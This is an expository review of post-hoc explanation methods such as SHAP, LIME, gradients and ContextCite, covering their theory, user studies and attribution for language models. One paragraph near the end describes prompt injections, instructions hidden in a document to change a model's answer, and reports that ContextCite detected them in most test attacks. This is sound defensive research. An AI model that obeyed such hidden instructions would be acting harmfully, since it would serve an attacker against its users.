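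Training might produce only models for which attributions work well. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight data sets. Five were tables of data on wines, credit applications, chess positions, bacterial proteins and the ages of shellfish, and three were the image collections MNIST, Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10.

For 20 test examples per network, they changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in each direction. They recorded whether increasing the feature gave a higher average output than decreasing it, and whether the output varied more than usual. Then they tried to predict both results from the attribution, using 40 different thresholds.

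- SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost all the experiments.
- For integrated gradients, a baseline of all zeros, which was the average of the rescaled tables, generally did worse than a baseline of each feature's minimum.
- On some tables, the gradient, SmoothGrad and a version of LIME that uses Gaussian noise did much better than guessing. In many other cases they didn't.
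- On images, every method was close to guessing.

This is stronger evidence against SHAP and integrated gradients than the theorem alone, because nobody designed these networks to make those methods fail. But SHAP failed partly because it compares a feature's value with other values in the data, while the test changes the value by at most 10% of its range. As in the experiments of Han and colleagues in the previous section, methods did better when they measured what was being tested. The test is still fair for people who use SHAP to decide which way to change a feature, which Bilodeau and colleagues show is common.

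The image results are harder to interpret. The gradient should do well when only one pixel changes slightly, but it didn't. Bilodeau and colleagues suggest one possible reason, which is that the networks for tables were simpler. Another possible reason is that changing a single pixel hardly affected the output. When they made the changes still smaller, rounding sometimes left the output unchanged. SHAP was at a further disadvantage because the software hid groups of pixels, while the test changed only one.

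Knowledge about a particular model can also rule out some of the theorem's counterexamples. If the lender guarantees that the score never falls as income rises, models B and D are impossible. An attribution of +0.4 is still consistent with both A and C, so the applicant can't tell whether earning more would raise her score. She knows it wouldn't lower her score, but she could have learned that from the guarantee alone.

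### Running the model instead

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know about the model, then running it on inputs chosen to find out. Occlusion maps already do this for one patch at a time.

Checking a single feature can take very few tests. Suppose the output can't change faster than the feature does, with both measured as shares of their range. A tester who wants to know whether raising the feature by up to 5% ever changes the output by 1% or more only needs to try increases of 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 5%. If the output changes by 1% anywhere in between, it must also differ from its original value at the nearest of these points.

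The number of runs needed rises exponentially with the number of features that change together. For ten pixels of a watermark, the same grid would need 5¹⁰ runs, or nearly ten million. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that roughly 20,000 random runs would detect such a change with over 90% probability. Their calculation assumes that the largest change isn't at the edge of the range. If it occurs only in a corner, where all ten pixels are at their limits, each run is about a thousand times less likely to detect it.

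An engineer can run these tests, but a loan applicant usually can't. She has only what the lender sends her.

### When an explanation adds information

In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) ask more broadly whether the recipient of an explanation learns anything about the model beyond the prediction. Their answer depends on what the recipient already knows.

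1. Start with the set of all functions that the model could be, given this prior knowledge.
2. Keep only the functions that make the same prediction as the model for the input x₀.
3. Of those, keep only the functions that would also receive the same explanation at x₀.

An explanation is informative if the set after step 3 is less complex than the set after step 2. Günther and colleagues use Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a set of functions can fit random labels. It draws n random inputs, gives each a label σ of +1 or −1 by tossing a coin, and computes

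the average of max over f in the set of (1/n) Σ σᵢ f(xᵢ).

For example, suppose the model is a straight line with a slope between −1 and 1. The recipient knows its value at x₀, and the random input is 0.5 away from x₀. The steepest rising line fits the label +1 best and the steepest falling line fits −1 best, which gives an average fit of 0.5. Once the recipient knows the gradient, only one line is possible. It fits one label as well as it misfits the other, so the average fit is 0. The gradient is therefore informative about straight lines.

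Under this definition, an explanation can also be accurate but useless. One that just repeats the score agrees perfectly with the model but rules out none of the functions left after step 2. The same is true of an explanation that always names the applicant's largest input value.

#### Negative results for gradients and SHAP

If the recipient knows only that the model is differentiable and that its output is between −1 and 1, the gradient isn't informative. The proof takes the function that best fits the random labels and bends it in a tiny region around x₀ until it has the required gradient there. The bend is too narrow to reach any of the sampled inputs, so the function fits the labels just as well as before.

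Knowing that a model is almost a straight line doesn't make its gradient much more informative. Adding 0.001 × sin(10,000x) to a function changes its value by at most 0.001 but can change its gradient by up to 10. Günther and colleagues prove that the gradient isn't informative about functions that stay close to a straight line but can have small, rapid oscillations like this one.

SHAP uses the model's output on a much larger range of inputs, so changing the output only near x₀ isn't enough to control the SHAP values there. But Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP isn't informative about decision trees of unlimited depth. The SHAP values at x₀ depend only on the average score and on the scores of inputs that share at least one exact feature value with x₀. With continuous features, a random input almost never shares one. A deep tree can therefore give the sampled inputs any scores by using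 tiny regions around them, while its scores elsewhere produce the required SHAP values.

The result holds even when the model is a sum of deep trees, one per feature. SHAP handles such models well, returning each feature's contribution at x₀ minus its average contribution. But a correct contribution at one income doesn't determine the contribution at any other.

#### Conditions that restore information

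For these explanations to be informative, either the recipient must know more about the model or the developer must add something to the explanation.

- *Bounded gradient and curvature.* If both the gradient and the rate at which it changes have known limits, the gradient is informative. A limit on the gradient alone isn't enough.
- *Shallow trees.* SHAP is informative about decision trees with a known maximum depth, provided the complexity measure uses enough random inputs.
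- *Attested local stability.* The developer supplies the gradient at x₀ together with a radius r and a number δ, and vouches that the gradients at any two points within the radius differ by at most δ times the distance between them. This is informative even when the recipient otherwise knows only that the model's gradients are bounded.

Under the third condition, the recipient can use the gradient to predict how the score will change, with a known limit on the error. By ordinary calculus, this linear forecast is off by at most δt²/2 at a distance t within the radius. If the slope is 0.2 and δ is 0.1, moving a feature by 0.5 should change the score by 0.1, give or take at most 0.0125.

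These conditions are less restrictive than the paper's title suggests. Günther and colleagues acknowledge that accurate image classifiers can have low curvature, so functions that are "simple" in their sense can still perform complicated tasks. They also can't yet say how much information an explanation contains. If the limit on curvature is very loose, the gradient is technically informative, but the reduction in complexity may be too small to matter.

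### Useful facts that count as no information

The negative results for SHAP may also sound stronger than they are. By the sum property, an applicant's SHAP values add up to her score minus the average score. If her score is 0.60 and the values add up to 0.25, she can infer that the lender's model gives an average score of 0.35, even if the model is a tree of unlimited depth and the explanation is formally uninformative.

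Anchors show the same gap. An anchor is a rule, such as "income above 30,000 and no missed payments", along with its precision, the share of inputs satisfying the rule that get the same decision. Günther and colleagues prove that an anchor with 100% precision is informative about trees of any depth, whereas one with lower precision isn't. But a precision of 99% means a random applicant who satisfies the rule has a 99% chance of getting the same decision. Most people would call that information, but it fails the definition because a deep tree can still give any labels to a finite number of sampled inputs while barely changing the precision.

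An attribution that is "not informative" can still be useful. The negative result is more damaging for the gradient because, without a limit on curvature, a gradient doesn't support even a probable statement about inputs at any given distance from x₀.

### Correlated features and retrained models

These results all concern a single fixed model. Caraker and colleagues instead compare models produced by repeated training on the same task. Their theorem is about overall rankings of features, for example by the average size of each feature's SHAP values across many inputs.

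Suppose income and savings are strongly correlated. One training run may produce a model that relies more on income, and another an equally accurate model that relies more on savings. Caraker and colleagues prove that no ranking can then have three properties at once:

- It is faithful, so its order matches the attributions of every model.
- It is stable, so it is the same for every model.
- It is complete, so it ranks every pair of features without ties. This is unrelated to the sum property.

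The proof takes four lines. A complete ranking must put either income or savings first, and a stable ranking keeps that order for both models, so it must contradict the attributions of one of them. Caraker and colleagues verified the proof in Lean, a language for checking proofs by computer.

Since the theorem assumes that the models disagree, its practical importance depends on how often they do. In a data set of breast tumour measurements, the perimeter and area of the tumour cells' nuclei had a correlation of 0.98. Across 50 tree-based models, the order of their attributions had a flip rate of 48%, out of a maximum of 50%. Across 20 neural networks, 87% of the 435 pairs of features had a flip rate above 10%. Kernel SHAP's random sampling explains only a small part of this, because rerunning it on a single network produced such flips for only 11% of the pairs.

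Correlation alone doesn't cause flips. In real loan data from Lending Club, Caraker and colleagues found three groups of correlated features but no unstable pairs, because one feature in each pair was clearly more important.

The theorem adds a limit that more accurate explanations can't remove. Both rankings in the example may describe their own models accurately, but a reader of one still can't infer that income matters more than savings in the world, or that it will matter more after the lender's next update. In a simulation with 25 models, 43% of 6,602 refused applicants had a top reason for refusal that changed with the model used.

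Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the attributions over about 25 models and reporting ties between interchangeable features. This better describes what the training procedure tends to produce. But the lender used only one of those models to refuse the applicant, and the factor that ranks first in the average may have been minor in her case. A lender that has to give the actual reasons for a refusal therefore can't simply replace its model's attributions with the average.

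### Would a reported error be enough?

A linear proxy that comes with an error and a neighbourhood can let a reader rule out models that a bare attribution leaves open. Suppose the lender tells the applicant that, for incomes from 30,000 to 50,000, her score is 0.6 plus 0.01 for every 1,000 she earns above 40,000, and that this is never off by more than 0.02. At 50,000, model B's score differs from the proxy's by 0.2 and model C's by 0.1, so she can rule out both. Models A and D both fit, but they give identical scores in this range, so she doesn't need to tell them apart.

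Software usually reports an average error, because no finite sample can establish the maximum without some limit on how fast the score changes. The applicant can still draw useful conclusions from an average. If the root-mean-square error over the neighbourhood is 0.02, at most 4% of the altered copies can have an error above 0.1, since 0.02²/0.1² = 0.04. This holds for any network. An average error would probably still fail Günther and colleagues' definition over all differentiable functions, for the same reason as the anchor with 99% precision.

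Like LIME's fidelity score, the error applies only to the kind of altered inputs used to measure it. It should also be reported in the units of the model's score. R² is relative to how much that score varies, so a reader can't tell from R² alone whether a typical error is 0.02 or 0.2.

### The argument over Article 86

Günther and colleagues apply their results to Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act. The European Commission's *Article 86* page describes it as a right to clear and meaningful explanations of decisions by certain high-risk AI systems that significantly affect a person. The organisation using the system must provide the explanation. According to RGPD's *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, the explanation must cover the system's role in the procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken".

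Günther and colleagues find it "hard to imagine" that local post-hoc methods in their current form could be appropriate under the Act. They think these explanations would need additional information, such as an assurance that the model is simple or that the explanation is locally stable. They acknowledge that the interpretation of such laws is still debated.

Their theorems support the claim that a bare attribution doesn't justify conclusions about other inputs. Whether Article 86 requires an explanation to support such conclusions is a legal question that the theorems can't settle. An accurate list of the factors that counted might qualify as the "main elements", much as US lenders can give principal reasons without describing how each one affected the score. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, goes further and says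 the explanation must enable consumers to challenge the decision effectively. An applicant who wants to argue that an error in her file led to her loan being refused would need to know what the model would have decided without the error, and an attribution with the sum property can't guarantee her that answer.

She would also have to trust the lender. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022), which shares two authors with the 2025 paper, had already argued against relying on these methods when the provider and the recipient have opposing interests. A lender could choose a neighbourhood where its proxy fits well, or misreport the error. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) studies auditors who collect a model's decisions and explanations and check them for consistency, and proves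 bounds on how many queries this takes. An auditor who can run the model on inputs of their own choosing can check a proxy's reported average error more easily, by drawing new copies from the stated neighbourhood and measuring the error again.

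## People using explanations to predict and debug models

An accurate explanation is useful only if people can do something with it. Researchers have tested people on three tasks: predicting a model's output, locating the evidence behind an answer, and discovering that a model relies on something it shouldn't. Doing well at one task doesn't guarantee doing well at another. For example, someone may see that a network's answer depends on a fox's ears without knowing what shape of ear would change that answer.

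### Predicting outputs with LIME

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested whether explanations help people predict what a model will do. The 32 participants, undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics, gave 2,166 answers. One neural network predicted whether an excerpt from a film review was positive, and another used census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year.

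The students took two tests, each with a round before and a round after they received explanations:

- *Forward prediction.* The students studied 16 examples with the model's answers and predicted its answers for new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations added, and predicted the same new inputs again. They never saw explanations of the new inputs, which could have given the answers away.
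- *Counterfactual prediction.* The students saw an input, the model's answer and an altered copy of the input, and predicted the answer for the copy. They then repeated this with an explanation of the original input.

The model was wrong on half of the inputs, so a student who always gave the true answer would match the model's answer only half the time.

Students in the LIME groups received five features with their weights, the constant term and the proxy's predicted output. This gave them the whole proxy model, unlike people who are shown LIME's pictures.

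| | Film reviews | Census records |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy before explanations | 62.7% | 70.7% |
| Change with LIME, in percentage points | +1.0 | +11.3 |
| 95% confidence interval for the change | −8.6 to +10.6 | +2.4 to +20.1 |

The census result is some evidence, though not strong, that a linear proxy can help people predict a model. Hase and Bansal tested five explanation methods on two kinds of data, and of the ten combinations, only LIME on census records showed a clear improvement. If no method had any effect, there would still be about a 13% chance of at least one result this extreme (p = 0.014) in ten independent comparisons. LIME may still help with text, because the interval for the film review result includes improvements of up to ten points.

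The students always worked without explanations first, so practice may also have raised their scores, an objection Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) make in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*. But on the census records, accuracy rose by only 0.3 to 5.3 points with the other four methods, so practice probably doesn't account for all of the 11.3-point rise with LIME.

When Hase and Bansal combined the two kinds of data, LIME's improvement was 5.3 points on the counterfactual test and 5.7 on the forward test, and neither was clearly different from zero. LIME should have been most useful on the counterfactual test, because a local proxy predicts the model's output for altered copies of one input. The only method with a clear effect on that test (9.5 points) showed students a similar example that the model had learned.

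One film review shows how a proxy can mislead someone who uses it correctly. The model classified the review as positive when it called a film "bittersweet" and "rich with human events", but as negative when the wording changed to "teary" and "vibrant with devoid events". LIME's explanation of the original had a constant of 0.91 and gave five words weights smaller than 0.04, which implied that removing all five would change the score by less than 0.2. The weights also describe the effect of removing a word, not of replacing it with "devoid".

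The students also rated from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed why the system had given its answer. LIME had the highest average rating on both kinds of data, including the film reviews, where it made no clear difference to the students' accuracy. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that students predicted better with explanations they rated more highly. This is a reason for caution about ratings like those Bhusal and colleagues collected for gradient maps, because someone could agree that a map gives enough information to understand a decision and still be unable to predict the next one.

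### Predicting outputs with salience maps

Colin and colleagues recruited 1,150 people online to test six salience methods. After removing participants who didn't cooperate, they had about 240 for each of three tasks:

- *Wolves and huskies.* The network relied on the background, as in the original LIME experiment.
- *Leaves.* The network distinguished two plant families whose leaves don't differ in overall shape, a difficult task for people without training.
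- *Foxes.* A standard ImageNet classifier often confused kit foxes with red foxes, and half of the photographs in the experiment were ones it got wrong.

In each of three rounds, participants studied five pictures with the network's answers and then predicted its answers for seven new pictures. Most groups saw salience maps while studying, but nobody saw maps of the new pictures. One group saw no maps, and another saw maps that a program had made without using the network, which marked the most eye-catching parts of each picture. Each group had about 30 people.

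The table gives the average accuracy over the three rounds. An asterisk marks a statistically significant improvement over no map.

| Map shown while studying | Wolves and huskies | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Eye-catching parts, unrelated to the network | 58.6% | 76.7% | 56.1% |
| Gradient | 65.6% | 84.8%* | 60.0% |
| Gradient times input | 65.7% | 79.6% | 56.7% |
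| Integrated gradients | 71.1% | 83.4%* | 58.7% |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0%* | 85.0%* | 55.6% |
| Occlusion | 74.9%* | 82.6% | 55.4% |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5%* | 82.6% | 53.7% |

Grad-CAM raised people's accuracy by about 21 points on wolves and huskies. Maps that didn't depend on the network gave no such benefit, so the gain didn't come just from maps making people pay more attention. But no method helped on the foxes, and Grad-CAM had the lowest score there.

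Colin and colleagues suggest that the maps failed on the foxes because they show which parts of an image the network uses but not what information it takes from them. If the map highlights the ears of both kinds of fox, people still don't know which property of an ear matters. They also found that methods were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence comes from only three tasks. Another possible explanation is that the fox network follows no rule simple enough to learn from 15 pictures.

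Participants probably compared several maps, noticed that the network relied on the background, and worked out a general rule. This required only that the importance promise hold for each picture and that the rule be simple enough to guess. These results therefore don't show that the prediction promise, as defined in the first section, holds for salience maps, because a map of one photograph doesn't predict the network's decision on another.

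Even then, methods that scored better on a standard faithfulness test were no more useful to people, and possibly slightly less. For this test, Colin and colleagues measured how fast the network's score fell when they removed the pixels a map ranked highest. They had only six methods and two tasks where any of them helped, so the result can't establish that faithfulness is harmful. In the task with wolves and huskies, the simplest maps tended to be the most useful, so a coarse Grad-CAM map may have helped because it was easy to read.

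### Both kinds of explanation on one task

Hase and Bansal didn't test any salience maps, and Colin and colleagues didn't test LIME, so neither experiment can show which kind works better. Nahulanthran, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Facial Expression Recognition*, tested both kinds in one experiment. They divided 280 people into seven groups and asked them to predict which emotion a network would see in a face. One group had no explanations, and three others each had a different kind: LIME, SHAP or a gradient map. The last three had versions of the researchers' own method, which identifies facial movements such as "nose wrinkler" in words, in a drawing or in both.

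Participants first studied 14 faces with the network's answers, half of which were wrong. They then saw 28 new faces, half of which the network had also misclassified, and chose both the emotion they saw and the one they expected the network to choose. Nahulanthran and colleagues report that people understood the network better with the descriptions in words, with or without a drawing. This fits the result on the foxes, because "nose wrinkler" describes both a location and what is happening there.

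The experiment included LIME but didn't test what is distinctive about a linear proxy. To make the comparison fair, the researchers showed the explanations from LIME, SHAP and the gradient as masked pictures in the same format, so the LIME group saw a salience map without the weights or the predicted score. Participants also had the explanations during the test. The studies by Hase and Bansal and by Colin and colleagues avoided this because an explanation can reveal the answer.

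*Conversational Explanations* (2025) uses the same task to test Grad-CAM, LIME, integrated gradients and SHAP. People see five images on which three classifiers give the same answers, compare the explanations, and choose the classifier they think is most accurate on other images. The researchers selected images for which the more accurate classifiers had more reasonable explanations, so someone could succeed by picking the classifier with the most sensible-looking map. This leaves out cases where that strategy would fail, such as an accurate classifier with a strange map.

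None of these experiments shows that people predict better with a linear proxy than with a salience map. There is some evidence for LIME on tabular data when people see its numbers. The evidence for salience maps on images is stronger, but only where the network follows a rule that people can see.

### When methods disagree about the evidence

Someone who only wants to locate the evidence behind an answer still needs to know which map to believe. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used explanation methods. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. For them, disagreement meant that the methods picked different top features, ranked features in a different order or gave them different signs. All but one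 thought the sizes of the scores weren't comparable across methods.

Krishna and colleagues then used rank correlation to compare how LIME, Kernel SHAP and four gradient methods ordered the features for the same predictions.

| Data | Methods compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs, ranked by superpixel | LIME and Kernel SHAP | 0.90 |
| Photographs, ranked by pixel | Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad | 0.001 |
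| News sentences, ranked by word | LIME and each other method | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| News sentences, ranked by word | Kernel SHAP and each other method | 0.2 to 0.4 |

In the photograph tests, LIME and Kernel SHAP had to rank a limited number of superpixels, while the gradient methods had to rank every pixel, so the results don't show that linear proxies agree more than gradient methods do.

On tabular data, the gradient consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed with integrated gradients, but the two pairs disagreed strongly with each other. At least some of this disagreement probably arises because the methods measure different quantities. In the model recovery test, the gradient and SmoothGrad recover a linear model's weights, while the other two methods multiply each weight by the feature's value.

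Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and industry practitioners pairs of explanations for a network that predicted COMPAS risk scores. When participants saw a disagreement, they said which explanation they would rely on. They chose Kernel SHAP 67% of the times it was an option, and gradient times input 7%. About a third of their reasons concerned the method's theory or how recent its paper was, and another third concerned how well the explanation matched their intuition. In 23% of the reasons, participants said that LIME and SHAP are better for tabular data.

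Fourteen of the participants had encountered disagreements between explanations in their own work. Half used personal rules of thumb, such as picking a favourite method, and five had no way to decide. Only two proposed measuring something, such as fidelity. Choosing the explanation that matches intuition is particularly risky when checking a model for faults, because a faithful explanation of a faulty model should look wrong.

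### When models disagree about the evidence

Even if everyone used the same explanation method, two models with similar accuracy could rely on different evidence. Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026) examined this in *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, using networks that predict how authentic people find an image. They used 1,367 AI-generated images rated by 25 people. They took six existing image networks, kept their weights fixed, and trained a small network on top of each to predict the ratings. They repeated this training ten times per network, with different random starting points and training images.

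They explained the predictions with Grad-CAM, LIME and a masking method that covers squares of three sizes around each pixel and averages the drop in the predicted rating.

| | Grad-CAM | LIME | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between maps from repeated training of one network | 0.78 to 0.99 | 0.76 to 0.88 | not measured |
| Agreement between maps from different networks | Low to moderate | Mostly low | Near zero, except 0.35 for one pair |

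The agreement within each network is less informative than the disagreement between networks, because retraining changed only the small network on top. Some networks were similarly accurate, such as Barlow Twins and DenseNet161, whose predictions correlated with people's ratings at 0.62 and 0.63. Others were clearly less accurate, so differences in accuracy may explain part of the disagreement.

Maps that differ may also each be accurate for their own network. Two of the six networks, VGG16 and VGG19, predicted authenticity almost entirely by tracking image quality, which correlates with authenticity at 0.84 in these ratings. After Re Depaolini and Hasson controlled for quality, these networks' predictions had almost no relationship with authenticity. The two networks' maps also differed from those of the other networks, as faithful maps should. The paper's main conclusion is that such maps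 can't establish which parts of an image make *people* think it is authentic.

Re Depaolini and Hasson compared explanation methods directly only for an ensemble that averaged the predictions of all 60 trained versions. LIME's proxy fitted the ensemble fairly well, with an R² of about 0.6 to 0.7, but its maps correlated with the masking maps at only 0.5 to 0.6. They conclude that LIME can't replace the much slower masking method. LIME replaced superpixels with the image's average colour, while masking set squares to zero, so neither map is a perfect reference for the other.

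LIME's average R² for the individual networks ranged from about 0.44 to 0.60, and Re Depaolini and Hasson say the maps should therefore be interpreted with caution.

Agreement between methods may help people spot likely errors even if nobody knows which map is right. *Explainable Deep Learning for Malaria Parasite Detection and Species Differentiation* (2026) applied Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP to a network that examines images of blood. The regions marked by any two methods overlapped by 0.58 on average, where 1 is a perfect match. The network was right 73.8% of the time when no method supported its answer and 89.5% of the time when all three did. A laboratory could therefore send the unsupported cases to a person, although the network's own confidence already identifies many of its errors. Adding the explanations to that confidence improved the score for separating right answers from wrong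 ones by only 0.024, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

Salience maps and linear proxy models can both mark regions related to a network's answers, but there is no good evidence that either locates them more reliably than the other. LIME, a linear proxy method, has the practical advantage that a user can check how well the linear model fits the network before trusting the map.

### Finding a cue that nobody suspects

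Salience maps helped people with the wolves and huskies, even though people had to work out the role of the background themselves. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied a harder case in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. An engineer receives a network that grades X-rays and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital's tag in the corner of some images. Such a cue is called spurious because it predicts the label in the training data but is unrelated to the medical question.

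Several things make the tag harder to find than the snow:

- Every photograph of a wolf or husky has a background, but many X-rays may have no tag. If 2% of the scans have one, an engineer who inspects 20 random scans has only a 33% chance of seeing it at all.
- The engineer also has to ask about the right answer. If the tag makes the network answer "pre-puberty", an explanation of a different class may not highlight it.
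- In both wolf experiments, people saw examples of the network's mistakes, which gave them a reason to look for a faulty rule. A network with a hidden cue may make few mistakes on the data the engineer has.
- Some cues have no obvious location. A slightly blurred background affects much of the picture, and people may not notice it even if a map highlights it.

Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, and added a cue (a tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) to the training images of one class. They counted a network as faulty if adding the cue to other images switched more than 85% of its answers to that class, and as sound if it switched fewer than 10%. They compared maps using structural similarity, where 1 is a perfect match. These are the results for the tag on hand X-rays.

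| Maps compared | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty network on a scan with the tag, against an ideal map of the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Sound network on a scan with the tag, against the same ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Faulty and sound networks on a scan without the tag | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

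All four methods highlight the tag when the network relies on it (first row), but they also highlight it, only somewhat less, when the network ignores it (second row). An engineer who sees a bright tag could reject a sound network. For the blurred background, the first-row scores are lower, between 0.13 and 0.21, so the maps hardly identify that cue even when the network relies on it.

The last row represents the case where an engineer has only scans without the tag. Guided backpropagation produces similar maps for the two networks, so it gives little warning. The other three methods produce rather different maps, but this doesn't help much in practice because the engineer has no sound version of the network to compare it with.

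Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half had trained a machine learning model. The researchers warned only some participants about possible spurious cues. One group received SmoothGrad maps. Another received scores from TCAV, which measures how much a class depends on a concept the user names in advance, such as a tag. A third saw the training examples that most influenced the classifier's answer.

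The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | Sound network, no warning | Faulty network, no warning | Sound network, with warning | Faulty network, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

A useful explanation should lead people to reject the faulty network, but without a warning, no group's median rating fell below the middle of the scale. Even with a warning, only the TCAV group rejected it. SmoothGrad was somewhat useful, because people who saw its maps rated the faulty network one point lower than people who saw no explanation. But a rating of 3 suggests that people doubted the network without discovering what was wrong with it.

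*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues in reply that some post-hoc explanations may reveal unknown spurious cues. It proposes a score for this ability that can be used to compare all types of explanation. A good score would show that the explanations contain a trace of the cue, but a person would still have to notice and understand the trace.

The 2022 experiments didn't include LIME or any other explicit linear proxy. The main evidence for LIME on this task is still the original wolf study, in which many students suspected the snow before they saw any explanation. So there is no good evidence that either kind of explanation helps people find a cue that is both unsuspected and hard to see.

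If an engineer already suspects a particular visible cue, Adebayo and colleagues recommend taking inputs that contain it and generating explanations for the class the cue might favour. The engineer could also add the tag to scans that lack it and count how many answers change, which is how the researchers identified their faulty networks. This test needs no explanation method and avoids the false alarms in the maps.

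## Both kinds of explanation applied to language models

Suppose someone gives a language model a long news article, asks when a firm lost its licence, and gets a wrong date. They may want to know which sentence the date came from, or what the model would have answered without that sentence. A salience map of the article is meant to answer the first question, and a proxy that predicts the effect of deleting sentences is meant to answer the second.

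### The score and the features of a prompt

For a language model, f is usually the probability of the answer it has already given. The model assigns each token of the answer a probability, given the prompt and the tokens before it, and the probability of the whole answer is the product of these probabilities. An answer of two tokens with probabilities 0.8 and 0.5 has a probability of 0.4. Long answers have very small probabilities, so researchers usually take the logarithm, which is −0.92 in this example.

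The answer stays fixed while the prompt changes, just as the class stays fixed for a photograph. One drawback is that if deleting a sentence makes the model give the same date in different words, f falls even though the answer means the same.

A feature can be a token, a sentence or a whole document. Smaller features locate the evidence more precisely, but they depend on each other more. Even sentences can depend on each other. In "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco", deleting the second sentence makes "he" refer to John instead of Charlie.

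### ContextCite fits a linear proxy to one answer

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, adapted LIME's approach to text that a model has generated from a supplied context, such as an article or a set of search results. Their method has four steps:

1. Split the context into sources, usually sentences.
2. Make altered prompts by keeping each source with a probability of ½ and deleting the rest.
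3. Run the model on each altered prompt and record the probability p of the original answer, converted to log(p/(1 − p)). A straight line can go above 1 or below 0, and this scale has no such limits.
4. Fit a weighted sum to the results with Lasso, which sets most weights to zero. The weights are the attributions.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe this as roughly LIME with a uniform kernel, because every combination of sources counts equally. In one example, 32 altered prompts were enough for a context of 98 sentences. An ordinary linear fit could not determine 98 weights from so few results, but this was possible because a statement in an answer usually depends on only a few sentences. If k of d sources matter, the number of runs needed grows roughly as k × log(d), so going from 100 sentences to 1,000 raises it by about half if k stays the same.

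The linear datamodeling score (LDS) evaluates the proxy on random deletions. It is the rank correlation, across the altered prompts, between the summed attributions of the remaining sources and the answer's actual probabilities. LDS tests part of the prediction promise, because it measures whether the proxy puts the effects of deletions in the right order but not whether it gets their size right.

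An invented context that states the same fact in two sentences shows the difference. The answer has a probability of 0.90 if at least one of the sentences is present and 0.10 if neither is. An equally weighted fit to the four possible prompts, without Lasso's penalty, gives these predictions:

| Sentences kept | Actual probability | Proxy's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Only the first | 0.90 | 0.75 |
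| Only the second | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Neither | 0.10 | 0.25 |

The LDS of 0.82 looks good, but the proxy predicts a clear drop when one sentence is removed, and removing it actually has no effect. This is the two-cat problem again. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect the linear proxy to fail in such cases and suggest that users check each proxy on a few held-out altered prompts before trusting it.

### How ContextCite compares with gradients and attention

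The comparison covered two small open models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, on two question-answering datasets and one dataset of news summaries. The gradient baseline summed the absolute values of the gradient for each source. The attention baseline averaged attention weights over all the model's attention heads, the units that compute them. These weights determine how much information a transformer, the standard architecture for language models, draws from each earlier token.

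With 32 runs, ContextCite matched or beat both baselines on LDS and on how far the answer's log-probability fell when the top-ranked sources were deleted. Attention came close on Llama-3-8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini. A variant that multiplies the gradient by the input did worse than the absolute gradient. ContextCite's LDS was lower when the sources were single words, possibly because words interact more than sentences do.

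ContextCite can also find prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in a web page or document to change a model's answer. It ranked the hidden instruction first in 90 of 91 successful attacks on Llama-3-8B and in 18 of 20 handwritten attacks on Phi-3-mini. This use relies only on the importance promise. In one apparent failure, the model refused to summarise an article about a town, and ContextCite ranked a sentence about a protester's self-immolation above the attack. The model refused even without the attack, so the ranking was probably right.

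Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, compared ContextCite with three newer methods. AttriBoT approximates the effect of deleting each source alone, TracLLM searches long contexts for influential passages, and TokenShapley works with single tokens. These are the LDS results for Llama-3-8B:

| Method | TyDi QA (questions) | HotpotQA (questions) | CNN/Daily Mail (summaries) |
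|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| AttriBoT | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| TracLLM | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| TokenShapley | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.26 |

ContextCite is best at predicting how random deletions rank by their effect, as expected, since it is fitted to random deletions. It isn't always best at finding the most important source. On HotpotQA with the model Qwen3-8B, deleting AttriBoT's top source lowered the answer's log-probability about twice as much as deleting ContextCite's (92 against 45), although ContextCite had a slightly higher LDS (0.87 against 0.85). So here too, the best method can depend on which of the two promises is tested.

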